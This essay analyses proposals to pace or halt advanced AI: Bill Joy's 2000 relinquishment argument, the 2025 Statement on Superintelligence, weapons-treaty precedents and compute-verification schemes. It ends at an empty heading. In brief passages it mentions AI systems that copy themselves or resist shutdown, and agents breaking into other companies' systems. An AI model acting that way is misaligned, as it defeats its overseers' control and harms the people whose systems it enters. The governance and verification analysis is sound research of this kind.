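Many of the signers were unsure what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company, valued the letter for creating "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In the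 game, such common knowledge could raise *p*, because each side learns that the other would also like to stop.

On 12 September Amodei published his own plan. Each company would admit outside evaluators and give them nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

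*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies. Amodei also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

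### Frightened companies and unworried governments

Vinge had imagined frightened governments, but in 2026 the fear was mostly among the people building AI, and the governments that mattered most did not appear to share it. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and protect American dominance. By October, Washington was losing patience with the AI leaders, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs*. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws, only a voluntary accord the companies had signed at the White House.

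Nobody has yet seen how governments would act in deadly fear. But Trump's remark supports Vinge's account of how they reason before they are afraid, since he treats winning alone as a prize.

Chinese developers carried on as Vinge would have expected, releasing 16 models in one month after Amodei's appeal, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. One DeepSeek engineer rejected the appeal because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He was concerned more with who would control the technology than with winning a race, and a promise to slow down would not address that. The releases don't show that American restraint let "someone else" get there first. For that, a Chinese company would have to overtake the American leaders because the Americans had slowed down.

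The American companies kept releasing models too. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic put out Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems, because companies finish training a model well before they release it. METR's data also ran only from mid-August to late October, so the estimate could hardly show the effect of a decision to slow down in September.

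OpenAI and Anthropic also showed some restraint. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Outsiders can do little to check this. Tech Trenches noted that only Anthropic knows the original date, but accepted that the company had probably delayed something, because it had also reported a delay to investors and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

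Anthropic adopted a waiting period of 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next, although Amodei wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone, roughly four to six times as long. Reuters attributed the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. The company may have had other reasons, but the gap is at least a rough sign of how much competition shortens the delay a company will accept alone. A strict reading of Vinge would not predict even a 14-day delay, since he expected competitors to take every advantage they could. A looser reading, in which competition shortens delays but does not eliminate them, fits better.

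All of this concerns delay, and neither the employees nor Amodei tried to prevent the Singularity. The success or failure of a slowdown would therefore not show whether Vinge was right that prevention is impossible.

### Sacks's objection

Sacks thought the companies were asking for help they didn't need. In his September post he told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down, because they already had a duopoly at the frontier. If their unreleased models were frightening enough, they could agree not to build superintelligence. He said that if they didn't slow down, everyone would know they had been seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect big companies from smaller competitors.

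His first point is strong for a short delay. Two companies that are months ahead of everyone else can stop for a few weeks without losing the lead, and both apparently did. Altman conceded part of it when he said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to the Associated Press's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The point is much weaker for a delay of a year or two, because others could catch up. Sacks himself thought China was very unlikely to join an agreement.

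His test of the companies' honesty doesn't work, though. In the version of the game where a lone win is worth 4, a player who sincerely wants both sides to stop will still race until something binds the other side. A cynical player who wants to burden its competitors would also race and ask for rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, had made a similar accusation in June, calling Anthropic's first proposal a "cost-free piece of rhetoric". His accusation has the same problem, because a company that races while asking for rules may or may not be sincere.

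In November Sacks objected that Amodei's plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use. This is a fair worry about audits and risk assessments, which cost a small developer more in proportion to its income. It applies less to the waiting period, which should slow the leading companies most because they have the best models to use in their research. VandeHei and Allen also mentioned safety advocates' reply that small models can be dangerous, especially when anyone can download and modify them.

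### Whether a lone win is safe

The companies' leaders disagree about how much winning is worth, which determines the outcome of the game. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely, although he promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Someone with these beliefs would place a high value on a win by a careful developer in a democracy.

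Altman and Brockman sound less confident. They wrote that even an AI with exactly the goals its makers intended might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it. This is closer to the view that a lone win is worth 2, in which case a company's decision should depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Altman and Brockman complained that they were making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. To help, they decided to publish a measure of their own models' progress, although they considered it commercially sensitive.

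In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Amodei's worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause that China does not join. He asked whether Amodei would consider an indefinite pause desirable if it included everyone who mattered, and suspected that Amodei would still oppose it. If Amodei would accept such a pause, the obstacle is what others might do, and a reliable agreement could remove it. If he would not, he would keep building even without competition, for reasons that Vinge's argument does not cover.

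## Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research, April 2000

Joy saw much the same competition as Vinge, but he thought people could still stop. The builders of the atomic bomb faced an enemy who threatened their civilisation. By 2000 the Cold War was over, and Joy thought people were pressing ahead because of their own habits, desires, economic system and "competitive need to know". He proposed "relinquishment", or limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

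### What alarmed Joy

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil was in an argument with the philosopher John Searle and said that people would become robots or merge with them. He gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Kurzweil named the author only on the next page. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

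Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and considered two outcomes. In one, the machines make their own decisions and humanity is at their mercy. This could happen without a revolt, if people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until society is too complex for humans to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the other, people keep control, but only a tiny elite controls the large systems, and this elite no longer needs anyone else's work.

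Joy found something similar in Moravec's book *Robot*. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Moravec thought taxes could support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. Joy took these passages to Danny Hillis, a computer designer he greatly respected. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, but this did not reassure Joy.

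### The argument by elimination

Joy did not set out his argument in order, and the essay wanders through his childhood, his career and his grandmother's views on antibiotics. Put into steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) can produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but one self-copying machine or organism can become many.
2. The weapons of the twentieth century took rare materials, secret information or large facilities. GNR takes mainly knowledge, so individuals and small groups could cause mass destruction.
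3. Companies develop GNR for profit, and its commercial uses are hard to separate from its military ones. Governments therefore cannot keep the work inside national laboratories.
4. Carrying on as before carries a serious risk of human extinction.
5. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left.
6. Defensive shields would not be ready in time, and developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop.
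7. That leaves relinquishment, "the only realistic alternative I see".

Joy expected computing power to increase a millionfold by 2030, which he thought would be enough to build an intelligent robot. He saw "only a small step" from there to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. The last step before the atomic bomb was large and difficult, but he warned that the last step to a self-copying machine might not be, so the breakthrough could come suddenly.

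Joy saw another reason to act early in the history of the atomic bomb. Its builders had feared that Hitler would get one first, yet they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mainly to momentum, since the first test was nearly ready. If he was right, a project is much harder to stop once it is close to success.

### The odds of extinction

For step 4, Joy relied on two estimates. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy also recalled that before the first atomic test, physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere, which is a hundred-thousandth of Leslie's 30 percent. Edward Teller, who had raised the worry, said he later ruled it out entirely.

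Joy did not say what period the 30 percent covered. A 30 percent risk spread evenly over thirty years is about 1.2 percent a year, but over five centuries it is about 0.07 percent. The lower rate would leave much more time to look for safer ways to go ahead.

Both estimates are also personal judgments about what happens if nobody changes course. To justify relinquishment, Joy needed to show how far it would reduce the risk and what other dangers people would face without the technologies they had given up, but he offered no estimate of either.

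### What Joy asked for

Joy wanted inspections like those proposed for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Inspection gets harder the more the forbidden work looks like legitimate work, so companies would have to open up their research. He suggested giving them new intellectual property protection in return. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom.

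He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction, and expose forbidden work even at great personal sacrifice. Whistleblowing can do more than the personal restraint that Drexler had dismissed, because one objector can expose a project that everyone else wants to continue. But it is least likely to expose small groups, which Joy feared most. If each member of a secret project independently has a one-in-twenty chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is about 92 percent for a project of fifty people but only about 14 percent for a project of three.

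Joy's immediate request was for something more modest, a much larger discussion of the issues. He had already raised them at two events sponsored by the Aspen Institute, and had proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take them up through its work with the Pugwash Conferences, held since 1957 to discuss arms control. He thought Pugwash had started roughly fifteen years too late for nuclear weapons and did not want to repeat the mistake.

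### Which research, who decides, and for how long

Joy's target in genetics was fairly narrow. He feared an engineered plague, but thought that golden rice, a crop modified to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if developed with care. In nanotechnology he feared self-copying assemblers. He named no comparable target in AI. His forecast of intelligent robots rested on faster hardware, so applying his proposal strictly might require stopping work on ordinary computer chips. Joy, who had spent years designing chips himself, did not propose that. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work on reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine such a day. This is an admirable rule for an individual engineer to follow, but an inspector could not apply it.

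Joy also did not say who would decide. He wrote that if people could agree "as a species" on what they wanted, they might understand what to give up, but he named no body that could reach such an agreement or settle disputes about it. He set no end date and no conditions for resuming the research. If the knowledge itself is dangerous, it is hard to see when it would become safe, so the restriction might have to be permanent.

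In the October newspaper article *Our Technological Future*, Dixon (2000) complained that Joy offered few practical measures beyond relinquishment itself. This is a bit harsh, given what Joy wrote about inspections and whistleblowers. But inspectors can't look for forbidden AI research without knowing what is forbidden.

### Whether the elimination works

Joy argued by elimination, but he left out or did not refute several alternatives, which weakens his argument. Of Drexler's safeguards, he discussed only the shield, not the limited assemblers or the sealed laboratories. He mentioned Moravec's idea of passing laws that require robots to be "nice", and listed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in a footnote, but did not argue that such rules would fail. He did not mention the possibility of designing an AI with safe goals, which Yudkowsky was already pursuing.

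Joy dealt with government regulation in a footnote, where he called relying on it "not a comforting thought". Yet inspecting companies worldwide to make sure they are not doing forbidden research would itself be a very demanding form of regulation.

He also judged relinquishment less strictly than the alternatives. He rejected shields because they might fail or do harm, but a ban might too. If, as step 2 holds, a few people with the right knowledge can build a weapon, relinquishment is more necessary but also less likely to work, because inspectors have to find those few people. Joy wrote that ideas can be freely copied and that "once they are out, they are out". He answered that verification would be difficult but not impossible, and that earlier treaties had already provided much of the groundwork.

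Joy's argument by elimination also assumes that each option must be sufficient by itself. Suppose a ban prevents nine out of ten dangerous projects, and a defence independently stops nine out of ten of the rest. Neither is good enough alone against a threat to the whole biosphere, but together they let through only one in a hundred. That might still be too many, but it is much better than one in ten, and Joy did not consider combining them.

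### The case for AI without self-copying

Joy worried most about the power of destructive self-replication. This worry applies more to germs and assemblers than to robots, which would need something like mines and factories to reproduce. Programs copy themselves easily, but Joy thought that at worst they could disable a machine or take down a network. That was a reasonable view of the computer viruses of 2000, but an AI that can plan and break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, could do much more.

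The reasons for worry that Joy took from Kaczynski and Moravec do not depend on self-copying, so the case for concern about AI does not require step 1. A society could become helplessly dependent on machines that people built one at a time, and people could lose control of a single superhuman machine that never copied itself.

The case for relinquishment is different for the dependence on machines that Kaczynski described. That dependence would develop openly, as customers and governments chose machines that made better decisions, so inspectors and whistleblowers would have nothing hidden to expose. To prevent it, people would have to limit which decisions they hand over to machines, and Joy suggested no way to do that.

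Step 2 also fits AI poorly, at least so far, because developing the leading systems of 2026 took huge data centres as well as knowledge. Joy could therefore have made a stronger case for relinquishing AI by treating it separately from the other two technologies.

The technologies Joy warned about have developed differently. In 2024 the newsletter Faster, Please! revisited his essay and judged that nanomachines like those he imagined were still a science-fiction cliché and that gene editing seemed more promising than scary. It considered AI worthy of serious debate, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

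### Joy's later statements

Joy got at least some of the discussion he wanted. He had given a short version of his argument to the American Academy in October 1999, when it admitted him as a member. An agreement with *Wired* delayed publication of the talk, which the Academy printed in its May/June 2000 *Bulletin* as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). By October 2000, according to Dixon, Joy was publishing follow-up articles and giving talks at least once a week, and was about to lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

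According to a news report in a message from Lias, a programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science helped sponsor a public forum at Grace Cathedral in San Francisco early in 2001, with Joy's essay as the starting point. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy to speak at Stanford in April* announced a later conversation at Stanford, on 5 April, between Joy and Katrina Heron, the editor of *Wired*. It was titled "Nirvana or Nightmare?" and was to include questions from the audience.

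These professional bodies provided forums for discussion, which fell far short of stopping any research. Joy also planned a book. In *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy (2006) told the TED conference that he had signed a contract and moved into a New York hotel room full of books on plague and nuclear explosions. He was in the city on 11 September 2001. Thousands of people then began writing about such threats, and he eventually abandoned the book.

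By the time of the TED talk, Joy had in effect stopped ruling out remedies and begun combining them. He had joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which had just raised 200 million dollars to invest in defences against pandemics and biological weapons. He still believed that more technology could not solve the problem by itself, and still wanted to limit access to certain information. But he now also called for "sensible defense", because no limit would stop "a crazy person".

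Joy gave one clear example of knowledge to restrict, the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. A few months earlier, he and Kurzweil had written in *The New York Times* that publishing it was very dangerous. Kurzweil had opposed giving up whole fields of research, so their agreement suggests that a proposal to restrict one specific piece of information wins allies more easily than a proposal for general relinquishment.

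Joy also said that regulation "probably won't work" and proposed compulsory insurance. Anyone doing something that might cause a catastrophe would have to insure against it, and would need to convince an actuary that the activity was safe. Forrest's point about liability also applies here, because neither an insurer nor a developer could pay for a destroyed biosphere. An honest insurer would have to refuse to cover the worst risks, so compulsory insurance would amount to a ban, with insurers deciding what to forbid. The idea is more promising for smaller disasters, but actuaries price risks largely from past losses, and new technologies have few.

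Joy told his audience that the policies he wanted were "not really in the political air right now". Five years later, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Joy* (2011), he said that people should proceed with caution but did not seem to be. He pointed to the nuclear accident in Japan, where engineers still had not stabilised the reactors after three weeks, and asked his listeners to imagine dealing with something that could replicate. By then he was investing in clean energy. He thought climate change was more pressing, and said he was not very good at policy work and found it depressing.

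In the same interview, Joy said the *Wired* essay was about a small number of individuals committing terrorism. That was one of its main themes, but the description leaves out the intelligent robots that had first alarmed him. CSGE's *50 Years of Advancements*, a notice for a more recent talk at Berkeley, still introduced him as the author of the essay, and also as an investor in and unpaid adviser to Nodra.AI. His role there is not obviously inconsistent with the essay, since he never said which AI research should stop.

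### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

Twenty-five years after Joy's essay, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, organised a demand aimed only at superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions hold: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong support from the public.

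Its website counted 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Prince Harry, according to Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

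The Statement is much more specific than Joy was about what should stop. It does not call for a halt to medical AI, other specialised tools, nanotechnology or genetics. But the organisers have not settled on one definition of superintelligence. The Statement's website defines it as significantly outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin defines it as outperforming all humans at "most" of them. A system could meet Hardin's definition years before it met the website's.

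The two conditions also give the prohibition a possible end, which Joy's proposal lacked. But the Statement does not say who would judge whether they have been met. A "broad" consensus might mean two-thirds of AI researchers or nearly all of them, and it is unclear whether scientists employed by the AI companies would count. Public support is easier to measure, though the results may be hard to interpret. In a poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64 percent of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because some of the other 95 percent may have been undecided. The public whose support matters also presumably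 includes people outside the United States.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the proposal, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. His description fits the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public support, because the prohibition would remain if every scientist agreed that a superintelligence would be safe but the public still did not want it.

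Joy wanted people to learn less about certain subjects, but under the Statement, scientists would have to learn much more about superintelligence before they could agree that it is safe. Some of that research would probably involve AI systems close to the forbidden level, and the Statement does not specify how close developers may come. It also does not describe any means of verification, which Joy at least discussed.

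In March 2026 a coalition of supporters that included Bengio and Rice repeated the two conditions in a Pro-Human AI Declaration. It also called for an off-switch and a ban on systems that copy themselves or resist being shut down, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Joy had earlier raised the same worry about self-copying.

In September, after leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their calls on the institute's behalf but said that the situation urgently required practical solutions. Four days later his colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, asked for limits on the use of AI to build better AI. Such limits are easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence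 itself, because inspectors can examine how a company does its research, but nobody can test a machine's abilities before building it. Inspectors would still need a rule for how much help from AI is too much, since Anthropic's model was already writing most of the company's new code.

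## Weapons treaties as a model for enforcing a halt

Joy believed that people could enforce relinquishment because governments had already given up some weapons. He called the American decision to abandon biological weapons a "shining example" and pointed to the later treaties on biological and chemical weapons. He saw the failure to control the atomic bomb in 1946 as a lost opportunity. These attempts turned out very differently, partly because outsiders could check some kinds of weapons work much more easily than others.

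### The plan to control atomic energy, 1946

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson of the US State Department published a plan written by a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal. Much of the plan came from Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Individual countries could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive materials.

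The advisers didn't think inspection would be enough by itself. If countries ran their own enrichment plants and promised to use them only for power, inspectors would have to notice small diversions and guess at intentions. But if only the authority could run enrichment plants, any other plant would be a violation, and inspectors would just have to find it.

In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb, destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out the details of control later. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in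 1949.

Joy quoted the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought Baruch's sanctions doomed the plan but added that Stalin would almost certainly have rejected it anyway. Disagreement over which side should take the risk first was probably at least as big an obstacle. Baruch wanted the Soviets to open their mines and laboratories while the Americans still had the only bombs, and the Soviets wanted the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

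### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and limited American work to defences such as vaccines. The military had doubts about weapons that acted slowly and unpredictably, and nuclear weapons already deterred attacks. Joy stressed another reason, that biological weapons would take an enormous effort to create but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily.

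The United States was therefore better off without these weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. In the two-country game, stopping is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so it needs no verification. A government would reason the same way about superintelligence only if it expected its own machine to do it more harm than good, even if a rival kept trying to build one.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the renunciation into a treaty. It bans developing, making or keeping biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

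The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

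Joy wrote eight years after that admission, but his passage on the treaty does not mention the Soviet programme. The omission is serious because the programme shows that a great power can sign a ban, hide a huge violation inside a legitimate industry and keep most of it secret for well over a decade. The groundwork for verification that reassured Joy was also unfinished. Negotiators had been drafting inspection rules since 1995, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets.

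### How chemical weapons inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, who work for an organisation in The Hague. Each member declares its weapons, the factories that made them, and any civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A member must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year. Inspectors check the declarations, seal and count the weapons, watch their destruction, and visit civilian plants to check that no chemicals are missing.

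Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. But no country has ever used this right, as Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. The threat of an inspection may deter some cheating, but nobody knows whether one would work against a determined great power.

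By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and handed over its declared weapons, yet investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Inspection was much less effective for weapons that countries hid than for those they declared.

### What an inspector can look for

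Inspection is easier when the forbidden work needs large facilities, uses scarce resources, and looks different from legitimate work. Joy thought the situation in 1945 was simpler than the one he faced, because civilian and military nuclear work were reasonably easy to separate and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test.

| | Visible facilities | Scarce inputs | Difference from legitimate work |
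|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Mines, reactors, enrichment plants | Uranium, plutonium | Fairly clear |
| **Chemical weapons** | Factories, for large stocks | Some ingredients | Depends on the chemical and the amount |
| **Biological weapons** | Few that differ from vaccine plants | Almost none | Mostly a matter of intent |
| **AI in 2000** | None | None | None |
| **AI in 2026** | Large data centres | Specialised chips | Unclear, so proposals limit the amount of computing |

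In 2000, an inspector would have had no clear way to find dangerous AI. Eurisko, which Yudkowsky considered the best AI in existence, was mainly one man's work, and ordinary office computers could run most AI programs. Nobody knew how much computing power a superhuman machine would need. If governments had banned any computer that matched Moravec's estimate for the human brain, about 10¹⁴ instructions a second, the ban would now cover a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that does roughly ten times as many operations.

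By 2026 the leading systems depended on equipment that is hard to make and hard to hide, so building them was much more like enriching uranium than growing bacteria. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, that another, TSMC, makes almost all of those chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory they use. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about 3 billion dollars, excluding the building and electricity.

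The chip supply may not stay so concentrated. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could buy because it was trying to build its own, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, inspectors will have to watch a second supply chain.

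Ordinary uses of AI are still hard to separate from dangerous ones, because the same chips that answer customers' questions can also train a more dangerous model. Since nobody can tell in advance how dangerous a model will be, most proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train it. This number is a crude substitute for a measure of danger, but inspectors can count it.

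### How inspectors would check an agreement on computing power

One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute is now called. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that could hold back superintelligence for decades. Its main rules are:

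1. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s and brings it into a declared site. It registers the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where it can, and updates the register at least every 90 days.
2. Monitors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Factories that they cannot monitor stop making AI chips.
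3. People may keep smaller clusters without monitoring, as long as they do not link them together to get around the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so this rule would affect few individuals.
4. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or give a model from before the treaty more than 10²³ operations of further training.
5. Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations has to submit the code and data first. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the training in writing. Below 10²² operations, nobody needs permission.
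6. Inspectors monitor the declared sites continuously. If they can't verify what some chips are doing, those chips stay off.

The 10²⁴ limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about three times as much computation to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train another one on the scale of DeepSeek-V3.

The limits on clusters and on training work together. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, take about a week to do 10²² operations and two years to do 10²⁴ if they run efficiently. Their owner could therefore train a small model freely, but training a forbidden one would be very slow. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours.

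Occasional visits would therefore be nearly useless at the largest sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that governments could start physical inspections now, but it supports using inspectors only alongside other methods, because inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The International Atomic Energy Agency already combines its inspections of civilian nuclear sites with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

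*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how people use AI chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as electricity use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Governments could use these human sources fairly soon, but cheats could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them.

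Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how "compute accounting" could combine some of these checks. The operator of a data centre records what its chips did. Inspectors rerun some of the work on computers that both sides trust and see whether the results match. The operator then has to show that the chips had too little time left over for a forbidden training run.

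The accounts would have to be extremely accurate. If a site with 10,000 H100s accounted for 99 percent of its chips' time, the missing 1 percent would equal 100 chips running full-time, enough to do 10²⁴ operations in about four months.

Scher and Thiergart's other suggestion is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when answering users, so slow connections would obstruct training but still let people use existing models. They give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. This would be a real obstacle to the largest training runs, but it would not be enough to enforce MIRI's much lower limit, because 128 H100s could do 10²⁴ operations in about three months.

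The instruments are still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all the data going in and out of a cluster, but offers only a schematic design. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia chip drew while it trained models, answered queries and did unrelated work. The tests included training hidden inside work declared as answering queries, the kind of cheating an inspector would worry about. But results from one chip may not hold for a data centre whose owner is trying to fool the instruments.

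### Better algorithms

The most serious technical objection is that better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could then train it in a week.

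The treaty organisation could lower the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both impractical and wrong. Their main answer is to also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and methods of spreading training over many small sites. The draft still allows work on specialised AI for medicine and other fields. This is very close to Joy's idea of limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, but it specifies much more clearly which knowledge to limit.

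Such a ban would be hard to verify. Scher cites a study that found developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the improvements behind two leading models. The draft treaty would leave a cluster twice that size unmonitored.

Scher nonetheless gives some reasons for hope. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need a lot of computing power to find out which are useful. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, and most of them would probably obey the law. Scher guesses informally that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold improvement would take more than forty years instead of four, even at 10 percent.

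That calculation assumes that people do the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, rather than many experts who might talk. Inspectors would then have to check what existing models are doing as well as who is training new ones. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing AIs were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that waiting would make verification harder. The easiest time for such a treaty has probably passed, since by late 2026, according to Amodei, AI was already greatly speeding up the development of its successors.

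### Hidden data centres

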